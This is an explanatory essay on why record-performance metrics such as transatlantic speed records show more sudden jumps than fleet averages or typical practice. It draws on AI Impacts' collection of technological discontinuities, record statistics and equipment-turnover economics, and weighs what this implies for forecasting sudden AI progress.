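# Record performance and typical practice in transport, communication and AI: which measures jump

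## Two ways to measure progress, and what counts as a jump

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, flying a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland faster than any ship had ever made the crossing. Ordinary passengers kept sailing, and according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, shipping companies began to give up their transatlantic liner services only in the 1950s.

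A record metric measures the best single performance so far, such as the fastest Atlantic crossing. A typical-practice metric measures what ordinary users get, such as the mean speed of a fleet, the median time a letter takes to arrive or the average price of a ticket. A single stunt or wartime weapon can move a record, sometimes by as much as decades of earlier progress did. An average over a whole fleet usually moves only after many owners and buyers have changed what they do. If this pattern holds generally, a history based on record performances will contain more sudden jumps than most people at the time would have noticed in their own lives.

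The question came up among people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), many of whom look to older technologies to judge how likely sudden progress is. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that years of argument had changed few minds. In response, the group collected histories of other technologies in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and used the frequency of leaps there as a starting estimate for AI. This matters because a large enough leap could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, the first possibility listed in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Google DeepMind's researchers cite the collection in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where they assume that general AI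 capabilities will not make large jumps, and so plan to test their safeguards step by step as models improve. Their assumption concerns jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data, not the pace in calendar years, so a frequency of leaps measured in years supports it only indirectly. Another problem is that most of the available histories track records. Only a handful of the 38 trends in the collection, such as the price of books in England or American deaths from syphilis, describe what happened to ordinary people.

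### Which things to count, and how to sum them up

A metric's name doesn't fully define it. Measuring "speed across the Atlantic" also requires choosing which craft to include (the population) and how to reduce their speeds to one figure (the summary).

A speed record depends first on the population, meaning which craft are counted. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (AI Impacts, 2019) counts any real craft that could, with high probability, have delivered a living person to the other side, so it includes the bomber that Alcock and Brown flew across. The Blue Riband, an unofficial title that shipping lines competed for, went only to the fastest passenger liner in regular service. Alcock and Brown were therefore ineligible, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that they averaged around four times the title-holder's speed. If the population is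 widened to anything that could carry a weapon, the first successful test of a Soviet intercontinental missile in 1957 adds a jump that the passenger record lacks. One company's fleet would be another possible population, with a different history.

So the Blue Riband is a restricted record metric. It goes to the best performance among services that people could book, so a one-off run by an experimental craft could not win it. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether a technology "jumped" comes from unstated restrictions like this one.

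The summary is the other choice. A maximum is the simplest, and *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives it a formal definition: if x₁, x₂ and so on are the scores of successive attempts at a task, the record after n attempts is

max{x₁, …, xₙ}.

Suppose four attempts score 5, 3, 8 and 4, and higher scores are better. After each attempt, the record is 5, 5, 8 and 8, while the average so far is 5, 4, 5.3 and 5. The record can never fall, but the average fell after the second and fourth attempts.

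The same ships can also have different average speeds, depending on the kind of average used. If a shipping line has two ships, one carrying 2,000 people at 25 knots and the other carrying 200 at 15 knots, the mean speed of the ships is 20 knots. The mean speed at which passengers travel is just over 24 knots, because most of them are on the fast ship. This traffic-weighted mean is usually the better measure of what ordinary users get. The median passenger, the one in the middle if all 2,200 were ranked by speed, travels at 25 knots.

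A high percentile, a value that only the top few per cent of a population reach, lies between the maximum and the average. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses one to study about 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, the paper takes the 99th percentile of each year's products (the 1st percentile where a lower number is better) and defines the frontier as the best value so far. This frontier is a kind of record, but a freak product or a typing error in the catalogue affects it less than it would a true maximum. In the median case among 29 capabilities examined closely, 1.46 per cent of products reached at least three quarters of the frontier value, and only 4.35 per cent reached at least half.

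In the same catalogues, the typical number of logic cells on field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose logic a buyer can reconfigure after purchase) changed while the frontier stood still. In nine years without any advance at the frontier, the median of the lower three quarters of products fell by about 36 per cent on average (an average change of −0.195 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). This does not necessarily mean that buyers got less for their money. Manufacturers may have been adding small, cheap chips to their ranges, but M'Hamdi and Jeong had no prices or sales figures to check this. Because they lacked sales figures, their "typical product" is a typical catalogue entry, and a part that sold ten units counts as much as one that sold ten million. Their data cover only products that were for sale, so the frontier excludes prototypes and laboratory devices.

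Cost per unit is the measure closest to what buyers care about, at least where quality stays roughly constant. VoxEU's *The transportation revolution in the North Atlantic* uses passenger fares, which speed records don't show, to study the spread of steam during a period when 22 million Europeans migrated to the United States, nearly all by steamship.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight metrics that a new cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, might improve. They include the amount of cotton the machine can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount users clean per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injured workers. An inventor could double the laboratory figure quickly, but the figure for users would also depend on how many of them bought the machine, how often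 it broke and who operated it.

### Counting a jump in years

Knots, metres and dollars do not compare with one another, so AI Impacts converts every jump into years. The idea is to ask how long the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and then to take off the time that really went by:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − (years since the last value)

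In the group's example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the device represents a discontinuity of 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, the formula measures how much earlier a level of performance arrived than the past trend predicted. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in one step, the result is zero. The step does not count as a discontinuity because it only returns the metric to its old trend.

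Sudden progress counts as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier trend, and as a large discontinuity if it equals at least a hundred. The device in the example therefore falls five years short of a large discontinuity. "Large" describes the progress relative to the trend, not its importance, so even a metric that hardly anyone cares about can have a large discontinuity. AI Impacts tried to exclude such metrics. It also wanted at least two earlier data points before measuring a jump, because with fewer there is no trend.

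Because the formula divides by the earlier rate, the same gain counts for more years when earlier progress was slow. If the metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the step from 600 to 800 would be worth ten years, less the five that passed, and the device would no longer qualify. If it had been rising by a fifth of a unit a year, the same device would be 995 years ahead of the earlier trend. This effect appears in the Atlantic record, where AI Impacts credits Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, with 1,465 years and Concorde, at 1,035 knots, with 19. The group attributes the first figure to causes other than technology, including chance variation in crossing times and the fact that Columbus knew where he was going on his second trip. If a metric has always been zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand before the first one leaves the factory, its rise to one counts as a jump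 of infinitely many years. The measure is meaningless in such cases, and AI Impacts sets them aside.

### Which trend, and how clear it was

The formula also requires an estimate of the earlier trend, and reasonable people can differ on that. AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last points of the period its researchers judge relevant. They treat the trend as linear (it grows by the same number of units each year) unless it curves upwards, and when in doubt they lean towards exponential (it grows by the same percentage each year).

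The choice between a linear and an exponential trend can greatly change the size of a discontinuity, even when the device and the data are the same. Suppose the metric in the example had started at 100 units and taken 250 years to reach 600. The average gain is still 2 units a year, so a straight line still gives a discontinuity of 95 years. An exponential trend gives growth of about 0.72 per cent a year, and at that rate the step from 600 to 800 takes about 40 years. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of about 35 years.

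Real series can be worse than this. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was roughly 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. There was no full history of the world's largest ships, so the comparison uses Royal Navy battleships. But the size of those battleships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, which in this case fell in the late 1860s. Grace reports that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

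Measuring jumps requires choosing where to split the history into separate trends, as well as what shape of curve to fit. AI Impacts found that land speed records contain no discontinuities of ten years or more if one straight line runs through all of them, but four, of 12 to 25 years, if the records are split into several lines. The group generally doesn't change the rate of progress it expects after one jump, but starts a new, faster trend after two in a row.

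A discontinuity is therefore also labelled "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-defined earlier trend, so that no plausible continuation of that trend would have reached the new point. If the earlier data were sparse or noisy, a point far from the best-guess line is not very surprising, however many years the formula assigns to it. The label rests on one researcher's judgement of each case, without a statistical test. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities in the collection qualified.

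Two Egyptian pyramids illustrate the difference. Grace counts the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, as a robust discontinuity because it followed about seven thousand years in which the height of the tallest structures had grown only from five metres to thirteen. The Meidum pyramid was taller still and is also a large discontinuity by the formula, but she does not count it as robust because, after Djoser, it was no longer clear which trend to extend. Her list of large robust cases also omits Columbus's second voyage, a discontinuity of 1,465 years. It includes the *Great Eastern*, though someone who takes the hyperbola seriously could reasonably remove it.

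## The theory: why one actor can move a maximum but seldom an average

Suppose that a thousand ships sail a route at an average of 10 knots, and the average has been rising by 0.1 knots a year. The fastest ship travels at 14 knots, and the speed record has been rising by 0.2 knots a year. Then someone launches a ship that travels at 44 knots. The record rises by 30 knots, which would have taken 150 years at the old rate. The mean speed of the 1,001 ships rises to 10,044 ÷ 1,001, or about 10.034 knots, which would have taken about four months at the old rate. The median stays where it was, because adding one ship shifts the middle of the list by only half a place.

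The mean's slower trend doesn't cause this contrast. At 0.2 knots a year, the same gain would be worth only two months.

Enough of these craft can make the mean jump too. If 31 arrive together, the mean rises to 11,364 ÷ 1,031, or 11.02 knots. That is just over ten years of progress at once, so it counts as a discontinuity. Thirty craft would fall slightly short of ten years. The record stays at 44 knots, which the first craft had already reached. The median still hardly moves. If the original ships' speeds follow a bell curve and the fastest makes about 14 knots, the standard deviation is about 1.23 knots, and moving the median up 15 or 16 places in the speed ranking adds only 0.05 knots.

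| Measure | Before | With one 44-knot craft | With 31 such craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 14 knots | 44 knots (150 years of progress) | 44 knots (150 years) |
| Mean | 10 knots | 10.03 knots (4 months) | 11.02 knots (10 years) |
| Median | 10 knots | 10 knots (none) | 10.05 knots (6 months, if it had been rising as fast as the mean) |

The arithmetic behind the mean is simple:

gain in the mean = newcomers' share of the fleet × (newcomers' speed − old mean)

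With 31 craft, the share is 3 per cent and the difference is 34 knots, which raises the mean by 1.02 knots. A single craft has a share of about 0.1 per cent, so it would have to travel at 1,011 knots, a speed Concorde could reach, to raise the mean by as much as ten years of progress. One extreme case can therefore move the mean, although it cannot move the median.

Weighting the average by traffic changes how much each vessel counts. If the 44-knot craft were large enough to carry a tenth of all passengers on the route, the average passenger speed would rise by 3.4 knots, equivalent to 34 years of progress, even though only one vessel had changed.

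Now suppose the lone craft sinks after its first crossing. The mean goes back to 10 knots, but the record stays at 44, and ordinary ships would need 150 years to reach it on the old trend. A chart of the record would show a sudden jump followed by a long plateau, while the bump in a chart of the mean would be too small to notice.

### How often new records come, and how large they are

New records don't require an exceptional builder, or even any improvement. The simplest model in record statistics has n independent tries, all from the same unchanging distribution, so nobody is getting better. Each of the n results is equally likely to be the highest, which means that the chance of the latest one being a record is 1/n. The first try is a record by definition, the second has an even chance, the third has one chance in three, and so on. Adding these chances gives the average number of records:

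1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records is about 2.9 in ten tries, 5.2 in a hundred and 7.5 in a thousand. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012), a review of the field, approximates it for large n as the natural logarithm of n plus 0.577. The expected number is the same for any continuous distribution. In this model, setting a record doesn't change the chance of setting one on a later try.

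Long waits between records are normal. Schmittmann and Zia prove in *"Weather" Records* that the highest result in a sequence is equally likely to come at any point. So after a hundred tries, there is an even chance that the next hundred will bring no new record.

The size of each step, unlike the number of steps, depends on the shape of the distribution, and above all on its upper tail, which describes how common extreme results are. Schmittmann and Zia calculate how the average record grows with the number of tries, t, for several shapes:

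- If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average record is t/(t + 1). It reaches 0.91 after ten tries and 0.99 after a hundred, and then has almost no room left.
- With a bell curve, the record grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of t, which is extremely slow.
- With an exponential tail, it grows as the logarithm of t. Wergen explains that each new record here equals the old one plus a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the steps never shrink, though they come less and less often.
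- With a power-law tail, where extreme results are much more common, the record grows as a power of t. In one of their examples it grows as the square root, so a hundred times as many tries would produce a record about ten times as high.

If ship speeds follow the bell curve described earlier, the next ship to beat 14 knots will on average beat it by about a third of a knot, which is less than two years of progress. A speed of 44 knots would be more than 27 standard deviations above the mean, so no realistic number of tries would reach it. If speeds above 14 knots instead follow the square-root power law, the next record would be 28 knots on average, twice the old one, and would have about a one in ten chance of being 44 knots or more. A tail this heavy can produce jumps equal to decades of progress by luck alone.

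When a distribution has a thin tail, new records beat old ones by less as the number of tries grows. With a bell curve, the best of ten tries lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the next record typically beats it by another 0.43. The best of a thousand lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the next record adds only about 0.27. With a power law, each new record is on average twice the last, however many tries came before.

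A record also moves in larger steps when attempts are rare and the underlying technology is improving. If the best achievable speed rises by 0.1 knots a year, yearly attempts raise the record by 0.1 knots each time, while one attempt every 25 years raises it by 2.5 knots. These larger steps look jagged on a chart, but they are not discontinuities because they only return the record to its trend. A record gets far ahead of the trend only when the distribution of results has a heavy tail or an effort is quite unlike the earlier ones.

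Steady improvement also changes how often records come. Wergen describes a model in which each result is random noise around a mean that rises by a fixed amount with each try. The chance of a record then settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. Over a long period, according to Schmittmann and Zia, the average record in such a model must rise in a straight line. It rises as fast as the mean because the distribution moves upwards without changing shape. In the ship example, the record rises twice as fast as the mean, so the fleet's speeds must also be spreading out, or more ships must be competing each year.

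*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) compared 171 series, containing 5,278 records, from sport, games, technology and experiments on evolving bacteria. Repeated draws from an unchanging exponential distribution reproduced almost none of the series. Technology records improved the fastest and, unlike those in the other fields, tended to speed up. Among the technology series, the tallest buildings and the largest pumpkins had the most clustered records, and both had switched from rare, small advances to frequent, large ones. The team, all postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, conceived and wrote the study in 72 hours, so its classification of the series is a first attempt. But its main negative result, that an unchanging distribution fits so few series, is hard to dispute, since most technologies do improve.

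Real attempts are often not independent either. Schmittmann and Zia took up the subject of records after a warm spell near Roanoke, Virginia, when temperatures beat the record for the date on five days out of nine. The local data went back to 1934, so the simple model gives each day a one in 65 chance of a record and predicts about one record in every seven spells of that length. The records clustered because the days shared the same weather. Similarly, ships that share a new type of engine may set several records that reflect a single advance.

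Records also hide much of what happens to everyone else. Berdahl and colleagues examined the New York City Marathon, whose course record fell by 15 per cent in the first five years and by only another 5 per cent over the next forty. From the record alone, the race looks almost static after 1975. The times of the top hundred finishers first improved rapidly and bunched together, and then, after 1983, their average became slower and the gap between the winner and the rest widened. A record cannot show a decline like that. (The top hundred are hardly typical runners, but they are much closer to typical than the record-holder is.)

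### What a one-off can leave out

A fleet with thin-tailed speeds would never produce a 44-knot craft by chance, so someone has to set out to build one. That person can ignore almost everything except speed. A record takes only one crossing, so the craft could carry a crew of two, cost more than twenty ordinary ships and need new engines on arrival. A shipping line needs a vessel that can carry many people in tolerable comfort, at a fare they will pay, and sail again next week.

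Drawing on several years of research for AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2022) argues in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new technology is "almost always terrible". The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little to save the first patient. He argues that this is because each change to a design improves only a few attributes, often at the expense of others. To get a First World War bomber across an ocean, its builders had to favour range even if it could no longer carry bombs. Anyone who refuses such trade-offs makes the task harder and is less likely to be first. Theodore Maiman built the first working laser while his rivals were pursuing designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

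A poor first version of a technology does not necessarily break a record. One of Korzekwa's examples, the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam power, was slower than a fast sailing ship, so it did not set a speed record. The trade-off still explains both poor first versions and record-breakers, because a builder who only has to show that something works, or only has to be fastest, can neglect everything else.

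Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project had to build a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He thinks that without those constraints they would probably have built a test device with no practical use first. A rich sponsor with an urgent practical need can therefore achieve a record and a usable product at the same time.

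A poor first version does not always mean a long wait, either. Korzekwa reports that surgeons successfully used a laser on an eye within 18 months of the laser's invention, and that nuclear weapons shrank from large devices to artillery shells in under ten years. He offers all this as an overall impression, not a statistical finding. Most of his cases began as candidates for discontinuities, and he thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the post's four main claims is mostly wrong. His sample does suit the present question, however, because it consists largely of the kind of advance that produces jumps in records.

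### Why the average follows slowly

Even a new design that is good in every respect joins a fleet of older ones. The economist Salter explained in 1960 why the older ones stay, and *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement* (Førsund and Hjalmarsson, 2008) reviews his analysis. The owner of an existing plant has already paid for it, so it is worth running as long as the price of its output covers its running costs. A new plant is worth building only if the price covers both its running costs and the cost of building it.

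An old ship might carry a tonne of freight for £8 in fuel and wages. A new ship needs only £5, but repaying its construction cost adds £4, for a total of £9. At a freight rate of £8.50, the old ship earns 50 pence a tonne towards its fixed costs and keeps sailing, while nobody orders the new one. If the rate rises to £9.50, owners will order new ships. As these enter service, the rate falls, perhaps to £9, and any old ship with running costs above that stops sailing, but the £8 ship continues. Best practice, the performance of the newest equipment, is therefore always ahead of average practice, which mixes equipment of many ages.

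This mechanism can also lower an average. When freight rates boom, owners can profit from bringing their oldest, slowest ships out of retirement, and the fleet's mean speed may drop even though no ship has become slower.

Førsund and Hjalmarsson build on Leif Johansen's stricter 1972 version of the theory. In his version, a buyer can choose among many designs before investing, but afterwards the amount of labour, fuel and materials the plant needs per unit of output is fixed. If this is right, an industry improves only by opening new plants and closing old ones. This assumption is extreme, since owners do refit ships and modernise factories. Johansen thought the best way to test it was to look at the equipment and talk to engineers.

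The American car fleet shows how slow replacement can be. According to the motoring site Carscoops, the United States has 289 million light vehicles, and sales of new ones in 2024 were 16 million, about 5.5 per cent of the fleet. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) gives an average age of 14.5 years for passenger cars and 11.9 for light trucks.

*Gas mileage up a gallon since early '90s* (Degroat, 2017) reports research by Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle showing that the fuel economy of all American vehicles on the road rose from 16.9 miles per gallon in 1991 to only 17.9 in 2015. Part of the reason was that improvements in new vehicles take time to reach the whole fleet. But slow turnover can't fully explain the small gain, because 24 years is long enough to replace at least three quarters of the fleet at the recent rate of sales. Buyers'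 growing preference for light trucks, which S&P Global Mobility also describes, probably offset some of the improvements.

Slower turnover does not increase how much faster each new ship must be to produce a jump counted in years, because it also slows the trend. If the thousand-ship fleet replaces 50 ships a year, each with one that is 2 knots faster, its mean speed rises by the usual 0.1 knots a year. For the mean to get ten years ahead of its trend within one year, it must gain eleven years' worth, or 1.1 knots, so the 50 new ships must be 22 knots faster than the ones they replace. That is eleven times the usual improvement, and the multiple would be the same if the fleet replaced 20 ships a year or 200.

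Agreement among the buyers matters much more. If only five of the 50 choose the new design, those five ships would have to be 202 knots faster than the ones they replace for the mean to jump. If all 50 buy 44-knot craft in place of 9-knot ships, the mean gets more than 16 years ahead of its trend in a single year. Buyers rarely switch together like that, because shipyards have limited capacity, buyers want to see a new design proved, and the first examples are expensive.

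### How little one more unit lowers the cost

An experience curve relates the cost of making something to the total number made so far. With a common illustrative rate, a fall of 20 per cent for every doubling of cumulative output, the cost of the nth unit is

cost of the first unit × n^(−0.322)

where 0.322 comes from the requirement that doubling n multiplies the cost by 0.8. The second unit is therefore 20 per cent cheaper than the first, and the tenth is about 3.3 per cent cheaper than the ninth. The 1,001st is only about 0.03 per cent cheaper than the thousandth. To get another 20 per cent off, the industry has to make a thousand more, and to halve the cost it has to make about 7,600 more.

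The effect of one extra unit is just as small when measured in time. If the industry makes a hundred units a year at this point, its costs fall by about 3 per cent a year, and one extra unit brings that fall forward by about four days. A single order can matter a good deal early in a product's life, but later it has to be very large to do so.

The curve describes gradual learning and does not rule out sudden change. An inventor may find a different process that starts at a lower cost. But that process has its own learning curve, and by Korzekwa's account its first unit is likely to be poor.

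### When an average can jump

In the ship example, the mean speed has a discontinuity if the share of the fleet that changes, multiplied by the average increase in those ships' speed, is at least one knot. The next table gives the speed the changed ships would need to reach if they had all previously travelled at 10 knots.

| Share of the fleet that changes at once | Speed needed for ten years of progress in the mean |
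|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1,010 knots |
| 1 per cent | 110 knots |
| 3 per cent | 43 knots |
| 10 per cent | 20 knots |
| 50 per cent | 12 knots |
| 100 per cent | 11 knots |

A jump in the measures near the top of the table requires an extraordinary machine, while a jump in those at the bottom requires only a modest improvement that reaches everybody at the same time. An average can therefore jump if one decision governs a large share of the fleet, or if an improvement is so cheap and easy to adopt that many people adopt it at once.

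Common ownership can make an average jump. If one company owned 300 of the thousand ships and fitted them all over a winter with engines that took them from 10 knots to 14, the mean would rise by 1.2 knots, or 12 years of progress. The new engines need not be near the frontier. Fourteen knots only equals the old record, so the record would not move.

Prices can change faster still, because a seller can change them without replacing any equipment. If a monopoly whose price has been falling by 1 per cent a year halves it overnight, customers get 69 years of price cuts at once. If a seller with only 40 per cent of the market does the same, and its rivals and customers do not react, the average price falls by a fifth, equal to 22 years of cuts. Telegraph tariffs could change this quickly, since a company or a government could set the charge for an entire network.

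A law can have the same reach if it applies to everyone who uses the technology, as a speed limit does. If a government limited all thousand ships to 8 knots for safety, the mean would lose at least 20 years of progress in a day, while the record would stay at 14 knots. But many laws cover only new equipment, and then the average changes only as fast as old equipment is replaced. *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy* (Keith, Houston and Naumov, 2019) explains that the effects of a proposal to weaken American fuel-economy standards were not obvious, because the rules applied to new vehicles, which stay on the road for many years.

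The last route needs no central authority. If the improvement is information that costs almost nothing to copy, such as a better chart of the currents, all thousand captains can use it within a season. One extra knot each would raise the average by ten years' worth of progress. A software update is the modern equivalent. Even when copying is nearly free, each captain still has to hear of the chart, trust it and have a ship that can follow the new course.

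A small technical gain sometimes crosses a threshold and abruptly improves the service available, as when an aircraft first has enough range to skip a refuelling stop. This makes the improvement term larger, but the share still depends on how many such aircraft airlines buy.

Unlike a mean, a median can jump even when adoption is gradual. Suppose that 44-knot craft gradually replace the old ships, chosen at random, over several decades. When the new craft make up 49 per cent of the fleet, the median vessel is still an old one, near the top of the old range at about 12.5 knots. When they reach 51 per cent, the median is 44 knots. The median has risen by more than 31 knots, while the mean has risen by only 0.68 knots. A jump in a median, although it is a measure of typical practice, is therefore not enough to show that many users changed at once.

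## What collections of technology trends show

One fast ship can triple a speed record while barely changing the average speed of a thousand ships. The best-known attempt to count sudden jumps in technology trends is the collection that AI Impacts built between 2015 and 2020. Its researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. They found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. One event can break several records, as the Pyramid of Djoser did in three overlapping series for the height of structures. Grace considers the number of events more interesting, since researchers can raise the number of discontinuities by defining more similar trends.

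Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, Alcock and Brown's flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic that superconducts (carries current without resistance) at over 90 kelvin, when the previous best was around 30.

The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, set an altitude record but had little practical use. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous record was about one mile. But they carried little explosive, the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city, and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth building. By contrast, the George Washington Bridge,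 whose span was far longer than the earlier trend predicted, was the busiest motor-vehicle bridge in the world as of 2016. A record-setting bridge can therefore serve many people even if the average bridge stays the same length.

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. These jumps accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress on average, and a typical trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of one in any year. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

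### Which measures jumped

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by subject and by how much of an activity's purpose they capture. The subjects were technical quantities such as the intensity of light, products such as ships, whole industries, and society at large. For the second sorting, a "feature", such as a ship's size, is a good quality that is far from the whole point of the activity. A "performance proxy", such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day, roughly measures that point. A "value proxy", such as the real price of books, also accounts for costs.

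| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. The three value proxies had none.

Nearly all the trends in the collection are records, including most of those that rarely jumped, so the contrast is mainly between different kinds of record. The collection therefore can't show whether records jump while ordinary experience doesn't. The researchers picked the trends because they looked jumpy, and Grace notes that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some types of trend than in others. She also says there were too few industry-wide and societal trends to judge. The three value proxies were particularly hard to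 measure, so the researchers could easily have missed a jump in them.

A few subjects also account for much of the total. Four overlapping series on the height of structures had five to eight discontinuities each, and two series on the size of Royal Navy ships had 17 between them, which together make at least 37 of the 88. The 17 naval discontinuities all disappear if ship size was following a hyperbola.

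The table does support a related claim, that narrow measures jump more often than comprehensive ones. This fits the earlier account of one-offs such as Brunel's *Great Eastern*, which was huge but never filled its holds and lost money for years.

### The closest comparisons in the collection

Nuclear weapons show the sharpest contrast between a record and a measure of value. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity of about 7,000 years, which makes sense only if the earlier trend was exponential. On these round numbers, strength had doubled every 500 years, so going from 2 to 4,500 times the strength of TNT would take about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years. If the trend had been linear, the bomb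 would have been about three million years ahead of it.

The same weapons were not clearly better in explosive power per dollar. The evidence on cost is weak, and it covers the new weapons, not what all users of explosives paid. The case shows that a device can be thousands of years ahead on one attribute and unremarkable in power per dollar, which is not quite the same as a record jumping while the average stays the same.

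Penicillin is even less suitable as a test of which measure is jumpier, although it seems to fit the pattern, because neither measure clearly jumped. American deaths from syphilis show no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1916 and 2015, and they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely. Reported cases also fell steeply without a discontinuity. As for record performance, Grace found on a brief look at the literature that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug among patients who took it. It was much less unpleasant to take, which made treatment more likely, but even that improvement continued a rapid trend, since doctors had still been using mercury shortly before the previous drug arrived.

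The data on Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 come closer to a real pair of record and typical measures. AI Impacts estimates, from poor data, that the gin put the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast and, as far as Grace can tell, continued on the same path afterwards. People kept using other methods of cleaning cotton for at least sixty years. Production also depends on land, labour and demand, so its smooth growth may have several causes, but the long survival of the older methods is what we would expect if equipment was replaced slowly.

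Book production appears to be a counterexample to the idea that only records jump. The measure is the total number of books that Western Europe produced in the previous hundred years, which is an aggregate rather than a record. It had five discontinuities between the years 600 and 1800, four of them large, and the last two followed the invention of the printing press.

However, the data have only one point every fifty or a hundred years, and with data that sparse, a change in the growth rate can look like a sudden jump. Soon after the press arrived, the doubling time of output fell from 104 years to 43. A century of growth at the new rate equals 242 years at the old one. If researchers looked only at the beginning and end of that century, they would calculate a discontinuity of 142 years, even if output had grown smoothly in between. Grace does not count any of the five discontinuities as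 robust, partly because the one at the time of the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

The price of books, which is closer to what readers experienced, also dropped sharply after the printing press. But it had fallen by a similar amount not long before, supposedly because paper replaced parchment, so the drop after the press does not stand out in the short price record available.

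### Wider samples

Choosing technologies without regard to whether they jumped would give a better idea of how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading mostly Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24 per cent of the sample) and guessed that a stricter investigation would confirm about a third of these as large and robust.

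Some shrinkage of that kind seems right. Sempere rated seven of the eight technologies that appear in both collections as plausibly having a big discontinuity, but the earlier, more detailed work found discontinuities in only three of the eight. He also suspected that his interest in the subject would lead him to see too many discontinuities.

His sample cannot separate records from typical practice because he judged each technology as a whole. For radar, he cited both the rapid improvement of radar sets during the Second World War and the falling effectiveness of German submarines after the Allies deployed radar. The sets' performance could be a measure of record performance, but the submarines' effectiveness depended on how many ships and aircraft carried radar.

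Berdahl and colleagues compared a still broader collection of 171 series of records. As in AI Impacts' collection, tall buildings had an especially uneven history, whereas records for supercomputer performance and the cost of gene sequencing came at a steady rate and showed steady exponential improvement. The team measured how clustered the records were by dividing the standard deviation of the waits between them by the average wait.

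This measure depends on when records are broken, not by how much, so a high score doesn't mean there was a discontinuity. The team also left out any series with fewer than ten new records. That excludes series in which one large jump set a record that stood for generations, which are the most relevant cases for a study of one-off jumps.

### Steps among products that anyone can buy

If sudden advances came only from stunts, prototypes and weapons, the frontier should be smooth without them. M'Hamdi and Jeong come close to excluding them from their data on 1.74 million electronic components. Their frontier tracks the 99th percentile of products on sale, which largely leaves out one-offs.

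The frontier still advanced in steps. The study counts a substantial advance when a capability improves by at least 26 per cent between one usable year of data and the next. Among 29 capabilities the researchers picked by hand, 49 of 63 spells of advance lasted one year. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year's gain averaged 79.3 per cent of the gain over all three years.

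The rarity of advances explains much of that percentage, which makes it weaker evidence of sudden bursts than it seems. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 per cent. Suppose that advances were all the same size, came independently at that rate, and were the only movements of the frontier. After an advance, the chance of no further advance in the next two years would be 79 per cent, and the first year would supply about 89 per cent of the three-year gain on average. The observed figure is lower. Missing data for some years also makes a gain spread over several years look like a single step. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that a comparison with models of smooth progress and of rare events is still needed.

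An advance after a long standstill may only return a capability to its trend, so a step is not necessarily a discontinuity. The study reports how concentrated the gains were in time but does not calculate how many years ahead of trend each one was.

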